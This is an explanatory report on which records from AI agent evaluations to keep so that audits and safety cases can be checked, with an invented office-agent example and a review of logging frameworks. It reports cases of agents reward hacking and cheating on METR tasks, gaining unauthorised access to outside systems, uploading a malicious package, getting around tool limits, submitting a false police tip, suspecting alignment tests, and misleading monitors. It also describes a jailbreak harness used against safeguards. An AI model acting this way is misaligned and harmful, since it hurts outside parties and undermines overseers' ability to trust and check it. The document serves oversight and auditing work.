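# What evidence from agent evaluations must be preserved for audits and safety cases

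## What records does an agent evaluation produce, and who relies on them?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator gives the agent tasks in a controlled computer environment and grades what it did. Some evaluations measure what an agent can do, such as whether it can break into a server, while others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions when ignoring them would be quicker. Benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), but agent benchmarks typically report only whether the agent passed or failed.

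The evaluation record behind each score consists of the instructions, the settings, the agent's actions, the grades and the list of everything that ran. It matters most to people who did not run the test. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against evidence or a standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both eventually require someone to examine the record.

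A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript (also called a "trajectory" or "trace") is the step-by-step record of a run. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits, and it usually writes the log too. The judge is the program, person or other model that grades the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a judge a "grader". It also divides the harness into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and records and grades the results. According to Anthropic, a score for "an agent" is always a score for a model and a harness working together.

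### An invented evaluation of 200 runs

Suppose a company has built an agent that handles requests to an office IT desk, and wants to know whether the agent stays within its permissions. Its engineers write 20 requests and have the agent attempt each one ten times, for a total of 200 runs, because a model's output varies between attempts. The agent may read and change anything in one project folder. It must not open the payroll folder or use the administrator's account, though nothing technical prevents either. For several of the requests, breaking one of these rules is the fastest way to finish.

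Engineers create much of the record before the agent starts work. They give the task set a version number, because a later correction to one request would change what the score means. They choose a model version and its settings, such as the temperature (how random the output is) and the most text the model may process in a run. They write the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and the tool definitions, which describe to the model what each tool does and what inputs it takes. They also build a sandbox image, a saved copy of an isolated computer from which every run starts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls all this the configuration, which its glossary defines as the "exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name".

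The last four words of that definition cover many details that a name leaves out. Inspect is a widely used harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The manual for its log format, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, lists fields for the task version, the model settings, the sandbox, the version of every software package and the exact state of the source code, with a flag for changes not saved to the code's history. Another field records any setting that an operator changed during the runs, and another records fallbacks, cases in which a different model replaced the one the harness had called. It can still be hard to work out exactly what the agent saw, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, because the task's author, the harness and the model's provider each supply part of it.

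Run 137, for example, begins with a request about a nightly backup that has stopped working. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the request and the tool definitions. The model writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out what to do, and then calls a tool to list the files in the project folder. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and returns the result, and the model reasons and acts again. A loop like this may last for a few calls or for thousands of steps. In run 137, the agent opens a settings file that contains the administrator's password but does not use the password to log in. It repairs the backup script and reports that the backup works.

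The transcript holds each message, each tool call with its inputs, and each result. Preserving the results is as important as preserving the calls. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). A test of permissions also needs a record of approvals. Inspect can log each time a person or program allowed, modified or rejected a tool call before it ran, along with the explanation, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*.

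Other records come from the computer on which the agent works. A monitor in the sandbox records every file the agent opens or changes, and a gateway at its edge records every network connection. Dubois and colleagues include such file operations and network requests among the things an agent's log may contain. The main question in run 137 is whether the agent logged in to the administrator's account, and the network record would show a login even if the transcript did not. The engineers also save the sandbox's final state so that they can check the outcome of the run. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In run 137, the outcome is whether the backup runs and the payroll folder is untouched.

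In this evaluation, a second model then acts as the judge and grades runs against a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. It marks run 137 as a violation because the agent opened a file containing a password. An engineer reads the transcript, decides that the rules forbid using the account but not reading a file in the project folder, and changes the grade to a pass. Kirgis and colleagues want the judge's input, rubric and decision logged with the agent's final answer. The human correction should be logged too, and Inspect has a function for this. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how an edited score keeps its old value, the name of the person who changed it and the reason.

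Of the 200 runs, 192 finish. Five stop when the sandbox crashes, and an engineer aborts three more after spotting a mistake in the folder settings. These eight belong in the record as well. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation fails or someone interrupts it, and a retry creates a new log without overwriting the old one. An analyst may have good reason to exclude incomplete runs, as Dubois and colleagues did when preparing cybersecurity transcripts for study. But the record must still list all 200 runs, or nobody can tell afterwards how many dropped out, or why.

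### The safety case built on the runs

The company reports no violations in 192 completed runs. That is a result, and it becomes part of a safety case only when someone states what it is supposed to show and why. The usual structure has a claim, an argument and evidence:

- Claim: when it handles office IT requests, the agent breaks its permissions in fewer than 2% of runs.
- Argument: the 20 tasks resemble real requests, the judge catches violations, and customers will get the same model, harness and settings, so the rate in the test is a fair guide to the rate in use.
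- Evidence: 200 runs, of which 192 finished, with no violation among those.

The claim of "fewer than 2%" is based on the absence of violations in 192 runs. If the agent broke its permissions in a share *p* of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no violation would be (1 − *p*)^192. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. A true rate much above 1.5% would therefore probably have produced at least one violation, so the result supports the claim with a small margin.

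The claim has little margin for error. If the judge's original verdict on run 137 were restored, there would be one violation in 192 runs, and the same reasoning would give an upper limit of about 2.4%, which is too high to support the claim. The eight unfinished runs could change the result even more. If every one of them had contained a violation, the rate across all 200 would be 4%. Ten attempts at the same task are also not really independent, which probably makes the true uncertainty wider. To check the headline claim, a reader therefore needs the transcript of run 137, the rubric, the engineer's reason for the correction and any surviving records of the eight runs that stopped early.

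The argument needs checking as much as the numbers do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this work holistic review in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and says it may include analyzing a safety case. Reviewers trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and examine the conditions under which the claim is valid. In the example, one condition is that customers get the settings the engineers tested. A reviewer can confirm that only by comparing the configuration in the evaluation record with the product's configuration.

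### The people who use the records

The developer is the first to read an evaluation's records, and often looks for faults in the test before faults in the agent. Outside evaluators check their own work in the same way. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each making ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by repeating variants of an apology that it could not comply. The pass rate alone would not have revealed these failures. They made the model's low score a poor measure of its ability, and AISI called this a serious fault in the results.

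An outside evaluator needs more from a developer to check an existing result than to produce a new one. Re-running a test may require a nearly identical model version and full documentation of the original procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this is often difficult. OpenAI recommends that reports on outside evaluations include the claim under test, the system and its tools, the time and computing budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks on the result's validity. OpenAI also gives the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception.

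Auditors examine more than evaluators do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit of a leading developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper describes four levels of assurance, and the auditor relies less on the company's word at the higher levels. For the office agent, an evaluator might add 200 runs of its own, while an auditor would ask whether the company's 200 runs were the only ones, who had the authority to change a grade, and whether the company had followed its own rules when it decided to release the agent.

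Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulatory bodies, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Under this proposal, a regulator may never read a transcript and would depend on the auditor's reading of the records. The records would be needed again if someone disputed the auditor's conclusion.

Incident investigators start from a known harm and trace its causes, and evaluation records can become their main evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack using about 1,300 transcripts and an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted.

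### Operating logs are a different kind of record

Most incidents with a product will happen while customers are using it. The evidence is then an operating log, the record a deployed system writes during use, which resembles a transcript in form. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to retain prompts, reasoning traces, actions and tool details from deployed agents, which is close to what the office evaluation kept for run 137.

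Customer sessions differ from evaluation runs, though. The engineers know that there should be 200 runs, so a reader can tell if one is missing. Customers start as many sessions as they like, so there is no expected total to check against, and nobody grades the sessions against a rubric. The engineers also control the sandbox, whereas in a real session the user may be the only one who knows some of what an investigator would want, such as the permissions the user granted or the software on the user's machine.

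Evaluation records and operating logs also differ in how much private information they contain. The office requests and payroll folder are fictional, so the company can keep the full record. An operating log contains a great deal of information about other people, and pseudonyms offer them limited protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Developers therefore delete much of what they log. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they stored nothing by default. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI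 Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months but does not prescribe fields for tool calls.

Neither record can replace the other. Agents combine tools and outside data as they go, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe. Operating logs can reveal such conditions, and can also show whether the 20 invented requests looked anything like real ones. What they cannot do is establish what the company knew on the day it released the agent. For that, an outsider has to go back to the evaluation record, and three questions decide how far it will bear the weight:

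1. Was enough recorded? If nobody logged network connections, the transcript is the only evidence that the agent in run 137 never used the password.
2. Is the record authentic and complete? Someone might have edited a transcript, or run 300 attempts and listed 200.
3. Can an outsider see it? The company may hold a full and accurate record and still refuse to show it, or have good reasons for showing only part.

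## Why is a reported score not enough to check a safety claim?

In the invented office evaluation, one disputed grade raised the upper limit on the violation rate from about 1.5% to 2.4%. The results of real evaluations have changed much more after someone reviewed the transcripts.

### A capability estimate that fell by half

METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of their successful attempts. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the predicted chance of success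 falling from high on short tasks to low on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent can keep running.

The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was first estimated at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring without doing the intended work. For example, an agent told to repair a program until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests. According to OpenAI, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

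If a safety case depends on the agent being unable to finish a full working day's task alone, the claim fails on the first estimate and holds on the second, because eight hours lies between them. A table of passes and failures could not show which estimate to use, because it records an honest success and a hacked one the same way. The lower estimate supports the developer's claim about capability, but the transcripts behind it also show an agent that games its tests, and the developer would have to address that in any claim about how the agent behaves.

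METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a score of 11.3 hours if attempts classified as cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the larger number is not a usable measurement. A reader who disagrees with METR about what counts as cheating can't recalculate the score unless the disputed runs have been preserved.

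Even the corrected figures depend on which runs the reviewers looked at. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs, so an unflagged hack stays in the results as a success.

### Sound scores from faulty tests

A test can be flawed even when every grade is correct. In AgentHarm, for example, the leaked file path revealed to the model that it was being tested. People use a high refusal rate on AgentHarm to argue that an agent would also refuse harmful requests from real users. Once the model had seen the path, a refusal could mean either that it declines such requests or that it had recognised the test.

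The leak does not prove that the refusal rates were wrong. An agent saw the path only if it triggered one of those errors. So an analyst whose transcripts include the error messages could separate the affected runs from the rest and compare the two groups' refusal rates.

Reasoning traces can qualify a score in a similar way. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model reassuringly answered almost everything correctly, but Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI, which reports both figures, treats these signs of suspicion as a reason to be cautious about the high score.

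*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder version of the problem, in which the software changes while the agent is working. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment. The booking site shows a location for the session, then changes it without notice. The agent passes if its final booking is correct for the new location. Claude Opus 5 passed none of 16 tasks with no further information, 2 with a reminder on the review screen to check the original page, and 15 when the screen displayed the current location.

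With differences that large, a final "pass" or "fail" means little unless one knows what the agent saw. If the updated location had never reached the model, a failure would have looked like carelessness by the agent. If the location had changed before the agent first opened the page, the run would not have tested how the agent handles outdated information.

EnvOS archives the application's events, the screens delivered to the model, the agent's actions and the final state of the data. It separately logs when the site served a page and when the model received it. After the run, separately written code uses the archive to check whether the run was a valid test before checking whether the agent passed. If the archive doesn't contain enough evidence to decide a point, the point stays unresolved.

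The researchers then tried the pipeline on records containing deliberate defects. It accepted none of 26 corrupted episodes whose designers had seen only the rules. On a second set, from outside, it caught 25 of 39, while simple log checks caught 4. All these cases were built for the test, so the results don't measure how often real evaluations have such defects. They do suggest that a detailed archive exposes faults that a quick look at the log would miss. However, the pipeline missed 14 of the outside cases, more than a third, even though it was designed to catch such defects.

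### Questions that nobody asked at the time

A score measures only what someone chose to measure before the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether other developers' agents had attacked anyone during testing. Anthropic could not answer this from its cybersecurity evaluation scores, which recorded only whether Claude had retrieved a hidden piece of text from a practice target.

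Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 stored runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. In each, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other people. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

That review missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

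Anthropic also changed its explanation because of the records. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers had restarted models from points partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. A safety case based on the July explanation might reasonably have treated the problem as solved once the connection was closed, but one based on the September explanation would need much more than a closed connection.

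METR also searched its own past evaluations. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The statement did not include the number of runs scanned or the search method, so an outsider can put only modest weight on it. An initial scan can also miss a real incident, as Anthropic's first scan did with the January incident.

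In October the question widened again, from attacks to any unwanted behaviour on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

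According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, most of these cases came from the transcript review that began in July. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, moved on to runs in which Claude was deliberately given internet access, and looked for milder cases only after finding no more severe ones. The review was still going on when Anthropic published its report. Rijo notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The examples show that these incidents happened, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often.

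The best-known example is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Both details affect how one judges the incident, and checking them requires the instructions and the page as the model saw it, as well as the tip.

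Police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the broadcaster 6abc. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. So 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, and nine more before it told the police.

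The evidence had existed since the first night. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had their own copy, marked as spam and never forwarded, but looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them. Keeping the log made the discovery possible, but to make it promptly, someone would have had to check the runs for unwanted form submissions in July. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the transcript would have disappeared six weeks before anyone looked for it.

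### What automated search can and cannot do

One objection to relying on transcripts is that they take a long time to read. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, and each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the agent. Dubois and colleagues accept that reading everything is impractical for large datasets, so they recommend sampling, with extra attention to runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. But reviewers who choose what to read may find mostly what they expected. Keeping transcripts also carries risks. In May 2026, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer left some sensitive model data open to access, although METR believes no attacker reached it.

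The objection is strongest when reviewers read transcripts to find rare events. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Sampling can reveal a common fault, such as a broken tool or frequent refusals, but it gives almost no support to a claim that something never happened.

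Automated search handles that scale much better. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Such searches can also find weaknesses before they cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors that searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found configuration errors that models had used without compromising any outside system. As long as the transcripts survive, anyone with access can run a new search when a new question arises.

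Search results depend heavily on how the searcher describes the target. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few, but manual review found clear refusals that contained none of these words. Language models handle varied phrasing better than keyword searches do, but they detect subtle signals less reliably than explicit ones. The transcript can also mislead them. New monitors that Anthropic tested on a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitors as well.

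No search can find an action that the harness never logged or a run that is missing from the pool. Anthropic's first scan missed runs because they were not in the pool, and people noticed only because they were assembling the files for an outsider.

A report that a search found nothing therefore needs an estimate of the share of incidents the search would catch. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If a search catches each incident independently with probability *r*, it finds all four with probability *r*⁴. That is still 5% when *r* is about 0.47, so a search that misses half of all incidents could also have found all four. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the archive, as Kadu and colleagues did with defects in theirs, would give a tighter estimate, at least for incidents that resemble the planted ones.

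## Which records does each kind of safety claim need, and do current tools keep them?

The records an evaluator should keep depend on the claim later made from them. A claim that an agent cannot break into a server needs different records from a claim that it would not try. OpenAI sorts the claims that outside evaluators test into three kinds: what a system can do, how systems compare, and how well safeguards withstand attack. It leaves out claims about what an agent is inclined to do, because researchers still need to learn how the harness affects such tests. The invented office evaluation is about inclination, however, since its agent can open the payroll folder and the company in the example claims that the agent very rarely breaks the rules.

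### Capability, comparison, safeguards and inclination

A capability score depends partly on how hard the evaluator tried. When UK AISI tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. According to OpenAI, performance was still rising at the largest budget. The harness also affects the score. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant parts of a long run available to the model.

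To check a developer's claim that its agent cannot take over a company network, a reader needs to know the budget, the tools, the harness, the number of attempts and whether performance had levelled off. If it had not, the score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability. The reader also needs the transcript of every failed run, because a refusal or a missing file can look like inability. A claim that an agent can do something needs less evidence, since one sound transcript can prove it.

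A comparison between two agents needs records of the tasks, budget and harness used for each, since any of these might explain a difference in scores. When METR enlarged its task set and moved from the Vivaria harness to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. A developer who claims that a new agent is no riskier than its predecessor therefore needs the predecessor's records too, or a way to run the old agent again.

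The attack may be the most important record to keep for a claim about safeguards. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different prompts. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried the pattern from turn to turn and kept using it after the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The jailbreak drew prohibited material from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. A test with only ordinary prompts could not have supported a claim about how the safeguards hold up under attack. To judge the result, a reader needs the attack harness, the effort allowed, the exact safeguard settings, and each attempt with the response to it.

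A claim about inclination needs evidence that the agent had a chance to misbehave. Suppose the office agent came across the administrator's password in only 30 of its 192 completed runs. The company could still say the agent broke no rules in 192 runs, but a claim about what the agent does with a password it has found would rest on 30 runs. By the same calculation as before, the upper limit on its rate of misuse would be about 9.5% instead of 1.5%. The company can identify those 30 runs only from the tool results.

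Inclination also depends on how the agent understood its situation, so the record needs to include the instructions, any cue that might have revealed the test, and the reasoning trace if there is one. OpenAI adds that a harness built for longer runs may change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for. A good result from a short test may not carry over to a product that runs for hours.

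| Kind of claim | Example for the office agent | Records needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It cannot gain administrator rights on a locked machine | Harness, tools, budget and attempts; methods for drawing out ability; transcripts of failures |
| Comparison | The new version breaks its permissions no more often than the old one | Tasks, grading rules, harness and budget for both versions; transcripts from both |
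| Safeguard | The approval step stops unauthorised logins even when a user tries to trick the agent | Safeguard settings; attack method and harness; effort allowed; every attempt and response |
| Inclination | It does not use a password that it happens to find | Instructions, rules and approvals; everything the agent saw and did; reasoning traces; signs that it suspected a test |

### Five things an auditor has to establish

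Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the end of an audit and ask what the auditor must be able to state. They arrive at five dimensions of auditability, each tied to a question:

- Action recoverability: what happened? The log must contain the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct each one. A database call without the query or the returned data falls short.
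- Lifecycle coverage: in what context did it happen? Retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents all belong to the context.
- Policy checkability: did the action comply with a stated rule?
- Responsibility attribution: who or what was responsible? The chain may run from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service.
- Evidence integrity: could someone have changed the record without leaving a sign?

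The framework is for deployed agents, but its questions apply equally well to evaluation runs. All five answers are necessary, and a log can do well on one dimension and fail another. For example, a log that records only the name of each tool call covers every action, but an auditor can't use it to reconstruct any of them.

The paper's main example is a company agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows only those two actions. The agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. It then changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the lookup and the sent email cannot tell whether the agent simply did its job or got around a block.

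Suppose the company has three rules: an email that follows a customer lookup needs human approval, the agent may retry a blocked email only after changing the text, and the email may go only to an address in the customer's file. If the two logged actions include their inputs and results, the auditor can check the third rule by comparing the recipient with the file. Checking the first rule requires a record of the approval, and checking the second requires records of the block and both drafts. The short log lacks these records, but a log of the whole sequence includes them. The approval record must also identify the draft it applies to, because the approval might have been for the blocked draft.

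Nian and colleagues give each rule one of three outcomes, which are comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. A rule is decidable only if every field it requires is recorded for at least one of the relevant steps. For example, if a rule requires emails to be approved and the log has no approval field, an auditor can't check the rule no matter how many emails are logged.

The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition. The definition is also slightly too strict. For example, if a rule requires an email to go to a colleague and have a manager's approval, an outside address proves a violation even if nobody logged approvals. But a safety case has to show compliance, and proving compliance with this rule requires records of both the recipient and the approval.

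A missing record can mean that an event didn't happen or that the harness didn't log it, so an auditor needs to know what the harness was set to record. If the log shows no approval for an email, the auditor can conclude that the email went out without approval only if the harness was set to log every approval. Nian and colleagues see the same ambiguity in whole phases of a run and suggest that harnesses may need to mark the start and end of each phase.

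In the office evaluation, a missing field could make the main result almost worthless. If the harness had logged the name of each tool but not its inputs, the judge would have seen that the agent ran commands and read files, but not which ones. "No violations found in 192 runs" would still be true, even though the judge could not have told in any of those runs whether the agent broke the rule against opening the payroll folder. A judge that can answer only "pass" or "fail" hides this problem, so the company should also let it answer "cannot tell" and should report how often it does.

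Later analysis can't restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover which agent in a group wrote which passage by hiding statistical signals in the agents' text. After they removed all identifiers, the method attributed between 21.5% and 24.5% of the material to the right agent, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. Most attributions were still lost, and someone has to plant the signals before the run.

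Recording the missing details as each call happens seems to take little time by comparison. The same group built Aegis, software that checks each tool call before it runs and logs the inputs, the output, the time and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis still records only part of the chain of responsibility, mainly which agent made the call and in which session.

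All of this evidence comes from the group's own tools, and the group has not yet fully audited any one system along all five dimensions. Its method also covers only rules that a machine can check from fields in a log. Checking a rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" takes judgement, even with a perfect record.

### A score for missing evidence

The five dimensions describe a whole system. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) asks more narrowly whether the harness kept enough evidence for someone to reconstruct the decision each claim is about. Solozobov calls this reconstructability and divides it into eight classes, each with a fixed list of required evidence.

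| Property class | Required evidence | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Tool; inputs; result or error; resulting change | A task or an attack succeeded |
| Permission recoverability | Requested action; decision; rule applied; authority behind the decision | The system allowed, blocked or escalated an action |
| Monitor visibility | Type of view; exact content shown to the monitor; its score or verdict | A monitor gave a certain score |
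| Policy-state visibility | Policy version; state in force; link to the time of the decision | The agent complied with a policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Acting agent; originating step; any delegation or human approval | A certain agent or person caused an outcome |
| Counterfactual replayability | Inputs to the decision; seed or known randomness; a reference to the run | An outcome was robust, not accidental |
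| Claim sufficiency | The exact claim; the classes it depends on; the evidence available for each | A step in a safety case holds |
| Evaluation-awareness confounding | Cues that this was a test; signs of awareness or deliberate underperformance; reasoning | The agent tends to behave in a certain way |

The score for a class is the fraction of its required elements that are present. An element counts as present only if identifiers tie it to the decision in question. A logged approval, for example, does not count if nobody can tell which tool call it belongs to. Reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect also counts as absent, but the cause is noted.

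Suppose the office company adds a monitor, a second model that rates each action for suspicion. It then claims that the monitor flagged an attempt to log in as administrator and that the approval system blocked it. This claim depends on three classes:

- Action: the record has the tool, the inputs, the error and the fact that nothing changed, so the score is 4/4 = 1.
- Permission: the record has the requested action and the decision to block it, but not the rule or the authority behind the decision, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.
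- Monitor view: the record has the type of view, the content and the rating, so the score is 3/3 = 1.

The mean of these three scores is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, and the minimum is 0.5. Solozobov uses the minimum as the main score, because ample evidence about actions cannot make up for missing evidence about permissions. The paper averages over all eight classes and advises against reporting that mean without the separate scores. If a rival company reported the same blocked login with no permission record, its minimum would be 0. The paper calls the difference between the two minimums, here 0.5, the overclaim gap, which measures how much less evidence one company has for the same statement.

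Whether an auditor can check a claim depends on which elements of the record survive. In the example, where the permission score is 0.5, the two surviving elements are enough to confirm that the system blocked the login, but they do not help an auditor check whether the right person made that decision. An evaluator can use the score to find incomplete records, but someone still has to compare the surviving fields with the particular claim.

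So far, Solozobov has tested only a simpler version of the metric. The released program looks for twelve items, including the exact model version, the raw messages and tool calls, and the identity of the judge or monitor. An item counts 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the score is the average. Solozobov ran it on four existing records:

| Record | Missing | Partial | Present | Score |
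|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public session from a coding agent | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| Public web-research run with a judge's verdict | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| Real Inspect log, made with a stand-in model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| Hand-built record in the style of Inspect | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.833 |

The two public records have equal scores but different gaps, so the list of gaps is more informative than the score. The coding session's record doesn't identify a judge or monitor. The research run's record identifies its judge but lacks complete raw messages and tool calls.

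The score of 0.458 overstates how much the two public records contain, because two of the twelve items do not come from the record. The person running the program supplies the purpose of the evaluation, and the program writes the statement of what remains uncertain. Without those two items, both records would score 3.5 out of 10, or 0.35. Their donors did nothing wrong, since they never offered the records as evidence for a release.

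A further test used two invented records of the same billing conversation, both marked as successful. The plain record scored 0.542. The fuller one, which added an exact model version, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and that monitor's ratings, scored 0.667. An automatic release check passed the fuller record and blocked the plain one because it lacked an identified judge or monitor. The check had no pass mark between the two scores.

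A record also needs to show which steps the monitor rated, not just name the monitor. In another invented pair, both records named the same monitor, but in one of them it had rated only one of the three steps that used tools. The two unrated steps were a transfer and the deletion of a record. A second check blocked the record with the missing ratings, because the monitor gave no assurance about those risky steps.

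These results come from one author's demonstration on existing or hand-built records, and only one of the real records came from an evaluation harness, so they don't show how common such gaps are. The full metric also remains untested, because it takes the minimum over the classes a claim needs, while the demonstration averaged twelve items. Solozobov chose the required evidence, and nobody has yet checked whether other auditors would choose the same. The lists also make no exceptions, so an action that only reads a file loses a quarter of its action score because it changed nothing that the log could record.

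None of the four records earned the program's top rating, "sufficient for named decision", not even the one Solozobov built by hand. All four fell short on the conditions for replaying a run under different circumstances. An evaluator who wants to meet the standard therefore has no example to work from.

### What Inspect and OpenTelemetry store by default

Inspect keeps most of what the office evaluation would need. Its log holds the settings, the input and output of every run, the messages and events in between, the scores and the errors. By default, it also includes full copies of images. Solozobov's program found error records in the real Inspect log but in neither of the public records. It marked the Inspect log down for lacking an exact model version from the provider, but the model was an offline stand-in, so this is weak evidence about logs from commercial models.

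By default, Inspect leaves out most of the raw traffic between the harness and the model. According to UK AISI, it saves the exact requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. That is enough for an engineer to confirm that the connection works. In the office evaluation, the saved calls would probably come from the earliest runs, and run 137 would have none unless a call had failed. An auditor would then have the harness's version of the conversation but no raw requests to check it against. An option makes Inspect save every call, but someone has to turn it on before the evaluation starts.

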